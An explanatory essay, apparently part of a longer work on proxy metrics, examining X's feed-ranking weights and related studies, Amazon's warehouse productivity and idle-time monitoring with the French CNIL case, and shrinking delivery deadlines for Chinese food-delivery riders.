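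In the last row, the photo ranks higher because of a change X made in July 2026. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight of a reply to their original posts. In a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led X to show them more of the same. He said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code raises the weight from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase rather than a fifteenfold one, and Bier gave no data on the reduction. His admission about replies is more persuasive than his claim about the reduction because it reflects badly on his own product.

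X has continued to adjust the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in late 2026. The weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for an unwanted post fell from about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own weight grew.

### What users said about the posts chosen for them

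The weights show what X predicts, but not whether people are glad to see the result. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The study also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order.

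For each tweet, participants said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, the hostility, and the effect on their view of each side. The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
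|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion the survey covered. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because they assumed that people return to a platform that makes them feel good.

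The last two rows matter most for Goodhart's law because they measure something close to the goal. People slightly preferred Twitter's choices to the newest-first ones across all tweets, but preferred the newest-first ones for political tweets. For those tweets, sorting by time did better than the ranking model, even though it predicts nothing about users. The study therefore supports the strong version of the law only for political tweets, and doesn't show that engagement ranking fails users in general.

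The ratings are also limited because they come from one moment and from paid online workers, who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The study did not test whether the worse view of political opponents lasted. To check for bias in the readers' ratings, Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 judge the slant, emotions and hostility of the tweets, and the results were in the same direction.

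### The values people hold and the values X promotes

Someone might want to see a tweet and still think they spend their time on the wrong things. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) therefore compared feeds with people's broader values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

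In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value. Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You, the ranked feed. The feed tended to promote posts that expressed obedience to rules, security in society and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for other people.

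To measure how well X matched each person's values, the researchers ranked the 19 values twice, by how much they mattered to that person and by how much X promoted them. They compared the lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if the lists are unrelated. They repeated the comparison for the posts available from followed accounts and for the posts people engaged with.

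| What they compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly followed accounts that expressed values they held, but X's selection of posts from those accounts leaned slightly against those values. The average correlation between people's values and those expressed in promoted posts was −0.15, which is closer to no relationship than to a strong negative one. In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. There is therefore stronger evidence for a difference between the parties than for the claim that X's ranking goes against everyone's values.

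Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the pattern. People like and repost what they agree with but sometimes reply to argue. If the model gives replies a high weight, it will show them more posts to argue with, which will draw more replies. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because posts that express Republican values attract most of the engagement on X.

This explanation fits Bier's account, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. The data on replies are also thin. The study recorded 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that percentage applies to the 961 acts, the figures in the last row of the table rest on about 65 replies. The study also ran in the weeks before a presidential election, when people may have argued more than usual.

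Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's figures, likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, match people's values fairly well. The problem is one rare action with a large weight, which X could fix more easily than a general taste for outrage.

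A list of 19 values is also an imperfect stand-in for what someone wants from a feed. A person who cares little about tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying before an election. A feed that included traditionalists' posts would match that person's values less well by this measure, though it might serve the person better.

### How the feed changed political opinions

Both studies judge the ranking against the accounts someone follows, which they treat as a deliberate choice. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

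In the experiment, switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with users who stayed on the newest-first feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalty did not change significantly.

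Moving people off the ranked feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the lists of accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists they saw there and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This may also explain why a 2020 experiment that switched off Facebook's ranking left users' attitudes unchanged, since they had already used the ranked feed for years.

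The result makes it harder to compare a feed with what its users want. If ranking shapes whom people follow, the newest-first feed already contains some of ranking's effects, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own baseline. Opinions about policy moved within seven weeks, so some of the preferences people state in a survey may also come partly from the feed. Asking people what they want is still better than guessing from their replies.

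A change in opinion isn't necessarily harmful, and the experiment found no significant effect on well-being. Its results are from 2023, before X introduced its present ranking system. The people who switched to the ranked feed had earlier chosen to avoid or leave it, so they may have reacted differently from a typical new user.

### Inferring value from many behaviours

A reply can mean either delight or disgust, so a designer could try to learn what each behaviour usually means before giving it a weight. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to do this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) and tried it on Twitter. They treat the value of a post to a user as something that can't be observed directly, and likes, replies and clicks as imperfect evidence of it. They also use a signal called the anchor, whose meaning the designer is willing to trust. On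 Twitter, the anchor was a button that let users ask to see a kind of tweet less often.

In simplified form, the method makes two assumptions. People press the button only on posts they don't value, and among those posts, the chance of pressing it doesn't depend on what else they did. It follows that

P(press, given a reply) = P(not valued, given a reply) × P(press, given not valued)

and the same holds for a like. Suppose people press the button on 4 in 10,000 posts they replied to and on 1 in 10,000 posts they liked. The last term is the same in both cases, so posts with replies are four times as likely to be unwanted. If people press the button on 1 in every 1,000 posts they don't value, then 40% of the posts they replied to were unwanted, compared with 10% of those they liked.

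This approach is attractive because a rare but clear signal can help interpret a huge amount of ambiguous behaviour. Milli and colleagues later described it as using passive engagement only to the extent that such engagement agrees with and predicts people's stated preferences. X's current formula is simpler. It subtracts points for a predicted tap on "not interested", but as far as the published weights show, that tap doesn't determine how much a reply counts.

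The second assumption is weaker. Someone angry enough to write a reply may also be more willing to press a button, in which case the ratio of four to one partly measures anger. The anchor also defines value narrowly because, like YouTube's star ratings, it applies to one item at a time.

### Ranking by what people ask for

Stated preferences can also replace engagement in the ranking itself. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than Twitter's.

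But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and, as readers had asked, attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

When tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed had much less hostility and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, so the tie-breaking rule determined much of the feed. The study used about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. With a larger supply, people might have found civil posts from their opponents that they wanted to read.

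In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rank posts by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's ranking score is a weighted sum, as on X, but it uses value scores instead of predicted actions, and the user sets the weights. If a user sets caring to 1, power to −1 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 6 for caring and 1 for power gets 5 points.

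In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two versions of their own feed and asked them to identify the one ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants were right 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Success ranged from 100% for protecting nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value got. According to the project's website, the success rate fell from 72.6% with one active value to 61.5% with several.

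These experiments test whether users can recognise the feed, not whether it benefits them. The website also reports almost no correlation between the value-ranked order and X's order, but this is too little evidence for its conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect what users want. The researchers reordered only posts that X had already selected for engagement, and a correlation within such a narrow group can be close to zero even if it is higher across all posts.

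The language model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for individual human raters. The model is therefore no worse than a person, but a one-point error can easily change the order of two similar posts. A model that misclassifies irony as sincerity, for example, would repeat that error in everybody's feed, whereas the errors of many separate human raters would partly cancel out.

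People's accounts of their own preferences are also open to doubt. In surveys and interviews about news, young adults said they wanted high-quality posts but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the platforms for ranking by engagement. Some were then asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, because people may try to make a good impression when they describe their own tastes. But blaming the platforms is convenient, and people might not use a feed they designed for someone else.

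Researchers can also rank posts according to a goal they choose. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, a browser extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down people's X feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed how people felt about the other party, whereas switching the entire ranking on or off in their own experiment did not. A targeted change may have a clearer effect because replacing the whole ranking changes many things at once, and some of their effects could cancel out. But somebody has to decide which posts count as anti-democratic, and a platform or government could use the same tool to make its critics' posts harder to find.

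Epstein told 404 Media that the prospect of "value echo chambers", where everything people see matches their existing values, is "very scary and dark". He speculated that many people would ask for variety if a platform gave them the chance to think about it, but said he had no data. His colleagues suggest looking for posts that express values shared across political divides.

### The case for engagement

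Platforms have good reasons to rely on engagement. It is far more plentiful than survey answers and predicts whether people will keep using the service. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X. Some of them presumably stayed because they liked the ranked feed, and the slight overall preference for ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit supports this.

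Tom Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), following a workshop with experts from industry and universities. They conclude that ranking by engagement keeps users, and that adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts can keep more of them. YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos, where viewing fell at first and then grew, shows how this might happen.

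Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early research that found no measurable loss of engagement when a feed ranked anti-democratic posts lower. However, a small experiment can fail to detect a loss of half a percent, which might matter to a large platform.

Besides adding a survey to the formula, Stray and colleagues want platforms to involve the people affected in deciding which values a recommender should serve and how to settle conflicts between them. They also want controls that people will use and measurements of long-term effects on users. Involving the people affected would help with the problem of the twenty tweets, where each reader's preferences did not account for the people on the other side. It would also be slow, and participants could disagree about the values as much as they do about the posts.

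People will try to exploit whatever a platform adds to its formula. After X published its weights in August 2026, The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) advised creators to write posts that people would want to send, quote or discuss. That advice is harmless, but other people simply ask for replies. In November X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and in its code, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards the post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. If it is, a language model now decides which posts push for replies, and people who post have a reason to find out which ones it misses.

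## Work rates and idle-time tracking in Amazon warehouses

Amazon measures much of the work in its warehouses by how many items workers handle and how long they pause. Both measures leave out things that workers want from a job. Workers can lose their jobs if their numbers are poor enough, and they have fewer choices about these measures than X users, who can close the app if they dislike what it shows them.

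### What Amazon counts

In Amazon warehouses, "stow" workers put goods into storage, "pick" workers take them out when a customer orders them, and "pack" workers box them. In the French warehouses, each worker uses a scanner, and every scan records what they did and when. Amazon turns these records into measures of quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024) by the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that a supervisor could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the last hour and any interruptions.

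For the United States, the fullest public account is the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. It describes three measures of speed:

- Rate is the number of times an hour that a worker must complete a task.
- Takt time is the time allowed for each task.
- Time off task, or "unknown idle time", is time when the worker isn't actively completing one.

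A worker can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. Suppose a picker must average 100 items an hour and rests her back for two minutes in every twenty. In Amazon's French warehouses, the idle-time indicator starts at ten minutes, so it would not register these rests, although a separate indicator can flag shorter gaps. Even if nobody questions the rests, they take up six minutes of each hour, so she has to pick at a pace of about 111 items an hour for the other 54 minutes to keep her average.

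According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's software starts disciplinary action when workers can't keep up, with increasingly severe steps that eventually lead to dismissal. Meeting the quota earns no reward. Amazon denies that it sets quotas, and the committee calls that denial false. Lewis Silkin's *Amazon fined for excessive and illegal employee monitoring* (2024) reports that Amazon executive Brian Palmer told the UK Parliament in December 2022 that the company can dismiss workers for missing targets, including those for hourly rate and idle time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured work. The threat of dismissal can do the same, especially for someone just below the threshold.

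Safety is one kind of unmeasured work. Workers told the committee that to keep up they regularly skipped steps such as using a ladder properly or asking a teammate to help with a heavy item. Asking for help slows two people down, so a considerate worker may hesitate to ask. Scanners also capture only part of some other useful tasks, such as training a new colleague or checking the process for errors. A gap between scans looks much the same whether the worker was chatting, using the toilet or comforting someone who had just been hurt.

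### How often workers get hurt

The Senate investigation lasted 18 months. Nearly 500 workers shared their experiences and supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The workers were not a random sample, since they had answered a call for evidence about unsafe work, so their accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

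The injury rates are better evidence of frequency because they come from data that Amazon itself reports. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry's warehouses.

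The two comparisons differ so much partly because Amazon is large enough to raise the industry average. Suppose that, for the same number of hours, other companies' warehouses have 10 injuries and Amazon's have 19, and that Amazon does half of the industry's work. The average is then 14.5, so Amazon is only 31% above it even though its rate is almost double everyone else's. Someone choosing between employers would learn more from the comparison with other companies. A few unusually dangerous sites don't explain Amazon's higher rate, since more than two-thirds of its warehouses were above the industry average.

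Recorded injuries are also a proxy. American employers must record injuries that need more than first aid, and the committee accuses Amazon's on-site clinics of keeping the official count down by treating workers themselves and delaying referrals to outside doctors. If the accusation is correct, Amazon's true injury rate is higher than its recorded one. Other companies may also under-record, though, and an employer that records carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

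Amazon replied in a post on its website that the main premise of the committee's report is "fundamentally flawed". It argues that if speed made its warehouses dangerous, injuries would have risen with productivity and speed over the previous five years, and says they did not. But a company can make work faster and still reduce injuries if it also buys safer equipment or improves training. In that case, injuries might have fallen further if people had worked more slowly. Amazon can also speed up deliveries by storing goods closer to customers, without anybody picking faster.

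The committee's comparisons of Amazon with industry-wide figures also can't isolate the effect of the work rate, because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in their machinery, goods or staff experience. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar jobs at different speeds or under different rules.

### What Amazon's own researchers found

After injuries surged in 2019, Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020, which its organisers described as the company's first comprehensive analysis of their causes. The project found a connection between speed and injury, as Washington state's workplace regulators had, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

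During the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and gave workers more time off. Soteria's researchers concluded that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time to customers", according to the Senate HELP Committee.

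The pandemic changed many other things about warehouse work, so the policies may not explain all of the reduction in risk. The public also knows the study mainly through the committee, which had only some of the documents. Still, the result is more informative than a comparison with other companies, because Amazon changed the consequences of a slow hour inside its own warehouses.

Leaders then told the team to look for ways to "maximize rates/productivity" without increasing injuries. In optimization terms, this moved injuries from the objective to a constraint. Injuries were already high, and they no longer had to fall as long as they didn't rise.

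Two years later the team found the connection again and proposed a slower pace for the jobs it had studied. Amazon rejected the proposal and had a second team audit the finding. That team suggested that injuries resulted from workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury". Amazon repeatedly told the committee that this analysis was accurate.

The pace of work can cause injuries even if some people get hurt more easily than others. If a given pace injures one worker in ten, differences in strength may explain which worker gets hurt, but the pace is still a cause of the injury. To rule out pace as a cause, an audit would have to show that similar workers get hurt about as often at a slower pace.

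In 2021, researchers on a separate study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Amazon could have used this number, which averages 194 movements an hour, as a limit. If each pick counts as one movement, someone who picks 250 items an hour will reach it after about 7 hours and 46 minutes, with more than two hours of the shift left. Workers told the Senate committee that they regularly exceeded 1,940 movements in a shift.

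Accounts of why Amazon didn't enforce the limit differ. The committee says the company first tested how a limit would affect "customer experience". Amazon told the inquiry that there were "technical reasons" involving a pilot programme, and added in a blog post that the study had shown the intervention to be "ineffective", according to Silicon UK. These explanations may all be true, since a pilot could both run into technical trouble and slow down orders. But Amazon could have tried another method if this one failed to keep pickers under the limit. If the method worked and Amazon dropped it because orders went out later, the company put delivery times ahead of protecting its workers from back injuries.

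### Tricks, games and self-protection

Workers adapt to the rate, just as uploaders adapt to watch time. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) report on two years of ethnographic research with workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres, which store goods and prepare orders. They followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. They found that the labour the system tracked didn't always match the labour people had put in, so somebody had to resolve the discrepancy. Workers felt that the system reduced them to numbers, and they resisted it with what they called "tricks".

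Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks through an older idea, the work game. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in an aeronautics factory where the staff sped up their machines to beat their quotas and earn more, which they called "making out". Neither pressure from managers nor the extra money fully explained how much they cared about it. Winning helped them resist the tedium of the job, but it also increased the company's output.

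Amazon's managers also turn speed into a game, according to the Senate committee. Winning mainly helps Amazon's workers avoid punishment, rather than letting them earn more, as the workers Burawoy studied could.

Cheon and Erickson distinguish active consent-resistance, passive consent-resistance and non-consenting resistance. These labels reflect that a worker can comply with a system and resist it in the same act, which makes it hard to sort responses into honest work and cheating. The 16 interviews show that such responses exist and what they mean to people, but not how common they are.

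It is reasonable to call a response gaming if it raises the number without the work the number is supposed to represent, and self-protection if it keeps the worker from injury, exhaustion or undeserved discipline. Some hypothetical cases show how the two can overlap.

| Response | Gaming? | Self-protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing small, light items and leaving heavy ones for colleagues | Yes | Yes, but it passes the risk to someone else |
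| Scanning one item during a long rest so that the gap stays under ten minutes | Yes | Yes, if the worker needs the rest |
| Asking a manager to correct time lost to a jammed conveyor | No | Yes |
| Working more slowly after a back strain and accepting a low rate | No | Yes |
| Skipping the ladder to save time | No, because the item does get picked | No, except against dismissal |

Skipping the ladder is the most worrying case, even though the worker did pick the item in the recorded time. An employer that looks only for cheating will therefore miss some of the harm its target causes. Rules against tricks could make things worse, for example by taking away the only rest a worker with a sore knee had managed to get.

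### The French case

The CNIL inspected Amazon's French logistics company in November 2019 after press reports about its warehouses. It also received complaints from employees. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million, about 3% of its annual revenue. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a business process personal data for its legitimate interests if the processing is necessary and doesn't override people's rights. The CNIL decided that three of Amazon's indicators failed this test.

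Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which reversed the CNIL on all three indicators on 23 December 2025. The table compares the CNIL's reasoning with the court's, as reported in PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

| Indicator | What sets it off | The CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
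| "Stow Machine Gun" | Two items scanned into storage less than 1.25 seconds apart | It monitors storage work to the nearest second | It helps to find errors and doesn't tell anyone how fast to work |
| Idle time | No scans for ten minutes or more | Workers might have to justify any pause | It ignores shorter pauses and doesn't govern legal breaks |
| Latency | A gap of one to ten minutes | Workers might have to justify even a very short pause | It covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

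The CNIL's summary makes latency sound like constant monitoring of every short pause, while the court treated it as a narrow check on whether people stop early or start late. The two bodies therefore disagree about how much the system records as well as how much monitoring is acceptable.

The Stow Machine Gun indicator is unusual because it flags people for working too quickly. Amazon said it needed the indicator to make sure workers checked items for damage or other problems, according to Silicon UK. It is a second proxy that corrects for a side effect of the first, since a worker under pressure to stow more items has a reason to skip the check. But it doesn't make the pace safer. One scan every 1.25 seconds is 2,880 an hour, so a person could stow at an exhausting speed all day without setting it off.

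The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners, but it objected to how much they recorded, because supervisors already had many other real-time indicators. In setting the fine, it also considered that the monitoring affected several thousand people, kept them under continuous pressure and gave Amazon an advantage over its competitors.

The court disagreed, finding that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). But it upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR by keeping all of these indicators for 31 days, whatever the purpose, and set the fine at €15 million.

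How long a company keeps detailed records can matter as much as what it measures. Suppose a picker handles 100 items an hour for 38 hours, then strains a wrist and manages only 40 an hour for the last two. Her weekly average is 97, which nobody would question. A manager who can still see the hourly figures a month later will find two very bad hours. The CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough for appraisal and training. Keeping only those totals would make it harder to build a case against someone from their worst hours, although detailed records can help a worker prove that a machine caused a delay.

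After the original decision, Amazon said it would switch off the scan-speed flag and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, according to BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*. The court's ruling removes the legal reason for both changes.

### Quota laws in the United States

Some American states regulate quotas directly. California's law took effect in 2022 and New York's in 2023. Both require large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota, and forbid quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet. Workers can also ask for records of their own speed. The Senate HELP Committee counted four states that had passed disclosure laws by December 2024.

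In June 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against their peers. Any law about targets is difficult to apply when a company does this, because the required speed rises whenever everyone hurries, and workers can't know at the start of a shift how fast they will need to work. The fine concerned disclosure, so it doesn't settle whether the pace was safe.

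Disclosure helps workers challenge a target, but it doesn't slow the work. A picker could know the quota, take every legal break and still far exceed Elderwand's limit. The proposed federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act would go further by requiring OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, to write a standard for hazards that cause muscle and joint injuries. It would also ban quotas that keep workers from following safety rules. Senators introduced the bill in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed that September, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions* (2024).

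### The same count with a different objective

Counting work doesn't have to hurt workers. Elderwand's limit uses much the same number as a pick rate, but as a maximum instead of a minimum. Software that counts picks could tell a manager when someone has done enough lifting for the day as easily as it reports that they have done too little. The pause in discipline during the pandemic also suggests that the effect on workers depends heavily on how a company uses its measurements.

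Research elsewhere suggests that algorithmic management varies in form and effect. Cheon and Erickson cite a study of food couriers by Kusk and Bossen that describes a "lenient" form, and other work in which surveillance made women gig workers feel safer. They conclude that the effects of these tools always depend on the situation in which people use them.

Employees in Germany can elect a works council, which has a legal say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A council might accept scanners for tracking stock but insist that managers see only team totals, or that nobody loses a job over a scan record. Pickers can also point out physical demands that the designers would miss, such as shelves that make them twist or items that need two people. Worker participation does not guarantee a safe pace, because a council might accept faster work in return for higher pay,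 and temporary staff may have little influence over the agreement.

A safer pace also requires more labor. If a picker makes 2,500 movements in a shift, a limit of 1,940 cuts their picking by 22%, and Amazon would need about 29% more picking time to fill the same orders. It could offset some of this by moving pickers to other tasks late in the shift, provided those tasks didn't strain the same muscles.

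An employer might keep the faster pace because managers take a high pick rate as a sign that a warehouse is running well and do not realise that the pace is injuring people. In that case the pick rate is a bad proxy, and better information could correct the mistake. Managers may instead know roughly how many injuries the pace causes and accept them because orders go out sooner. The pick rate is then a good measure of what the company has chosen to pursue, and a more accurate metric would not help injured workers.

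The Senate committee thinks Amazon falls into the second group, at least since its leaders read Soteria's findings. Amazon would be closer to the first group if its leaders sincerely believed the "frailty" explanation it prefers. They had a financial interest in believing it, but they also had a cheap way to test it, by slowing the pace in some warehouses and comparing the injuries.

If an employer knows that its work rates cause injuries and accepts this, the remedy has to be a firm limit or higher fines. OSHA's maximum penalty for a serious violation is just over $16,000. The fines it proposed for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000, while Amazon's profit in 2023 alone was $36.9 billion. The Senate HELP Committee recommends raising the maximum for wilful and repeated violations to $700,000. Fifty fines of that size would total $35 million, or about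 0.1% of Amazon's 2023 profit. Companies also have other financial reasons to prevent injuries, which lead to compensation claims, absences and staff turnover.

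## Delivery-time estimates and rider scores in food delivery

Food delivery riders have a deadline for every order. Software sets the deadline based on earlier trips, so a rider who hurries can shorten later deadlines for everyone. Some platforms also score riders on punctuality or availability and use the scores to decide who gets the best work.

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of research and interviews with about 30 riders. The website Chuang (2020) translated it into English. It covers Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Flash Shopping), the two platforms that dominated food delivery in China and had about three million riders each.

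### How fast trips shorten the next deadline

Customers want a hot meal at roughly the promised time, and riders want a decent income and a safe journey home. The platforms judged riders largely by whether each order arrived within its time limit. In 2020, a freelance rider who was even a minute late lost half the delivery fee. Other riders belonged to local delivery stations, which usually kept late orders below 3% of the total. Every year, the stations in the bottom tenth of their region risked elimination, so some stations would be at risk even if all riders got faster.

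Riders responded by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. One rider in Shanghai estimated that going the wrong way saved him five minutes per delivery. The platform's software then used these fast trips to estimate how long later deliveries should take. Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms food giants delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020) describes a "vicious cycle" in which riders who race to meet a time limit get a shorter one next time.

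Suppose riders try to finish 5% under the limit to avoid the penalty, and their new times become the limit each time the software is retrained. A 60-minute limit drops to 57 minutes after one round, 51 after three, 44 after six and about 38 after nine, since 60 × 0.95⁹ = 37.8. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that riders should break the law. The limit stops shrinking only when riders can't go any faster and start arriving late, so it settles near the fastest pace they can manage, which may be far from safe.

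A real delivery limit fell by a similar amount. A former Meituan station manager, whom Renwu calls Jin Zhuangzhuang, recalled that the maximum time for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. But the yearly drops of 25% and 16% are much larger than the steps in the illustration, and Jin said Meituan had sent him "speed up" notices three times, so people at the company seem to have chosen at least part of the reduction. Better dispatching may also have saved time without making anyone ride faster. Renwu's interviews show how the loop could work, but not how much of the reduction it caused.

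To avoid a penalty, some riders tapped "delivered" while they were still waiting for a lift, although they risked a fine of 500 yuan if the customer complained. If the software learned from those records too, it would have underestimated the time needed to reach those buildings.

### Delays that riders cannot control

Delivery time also depends on cooks, lifts and traffic lights. A senior algorithm expert at Meituan admitted that the company found it very hard to predict how long a restaurant would take to prepare an order. One rider waited 40 minutes for a soup that nobody had started to cook. Another reported that the app listed a customer as 5 km away when the ride was 7 km.

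Because the limit covers the whole delivery, the rider has to make up for any delay in the kitchen, while the restaurant pays nothing if the meal is late. If a 38-minute limit allows 15 minutes for cooking and the food takes 25, the rider has 13 minutes left for everything else instead of 23.

Bonuses could make a single late order expensive. According to one Meituan rider, anyone who completed 200 orders in a week with at least 97% on time earned an extra 220 yuan. A rider with exactly 200 orders could be late on six, but a seventh would lower the rate to 96.5% and lose them the whole bonus. Near the end of the week, a rider who already had six late orders therefore had a strong reason to run a red light to avoid another.

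Chuang's translation cites police accident counts of roughly one rider casualty every two days in Shanghai in the first half of 2017, and 155 casualties in Chengdu in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, considers shrinking time limits the most important cause of these accidents. The counts can't confirm this because they don't include the number of trips, and more people were becoming riders every year. The riders' accounts are better evidence of why they break traffic laws. One estimated that if he obeyed every law, he could deliver only half as many orders.

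The platforms' safety measures sometimes made things worse. In a spot check called "Smiling Action", Meituan gave riders five minutes to stop and send a photo showing their face, helmet and uniform. Some riders passed with old photos of other people, and one who didn't hear the alert lost 400 yuan. Meituan also interrupted deliveries with compulsory safety videos. A speeding bicycle hit one rider who had pulled over to watch his, and he sprained his ankle.

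### What fast dispatch is worth

Software matches orders to riders far better than a person could. A rider with five orders has ten stops, and each pickup must come before its delivery, which leaves 113,400 possible sequences. Meituan's engineers have described a system that can assign 10,000 orders to 10,000 riders in a second. In 2017 they reported that better algorithms let four riders do the work of five.

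In principle everyone can gain from this. If each rider completes 25% more orders an hour for the same fee per order, hourly pay also rises by 25%. But if the platform then cuts the fee by 20%, riders do more work each hour for the same hourly pay as before.

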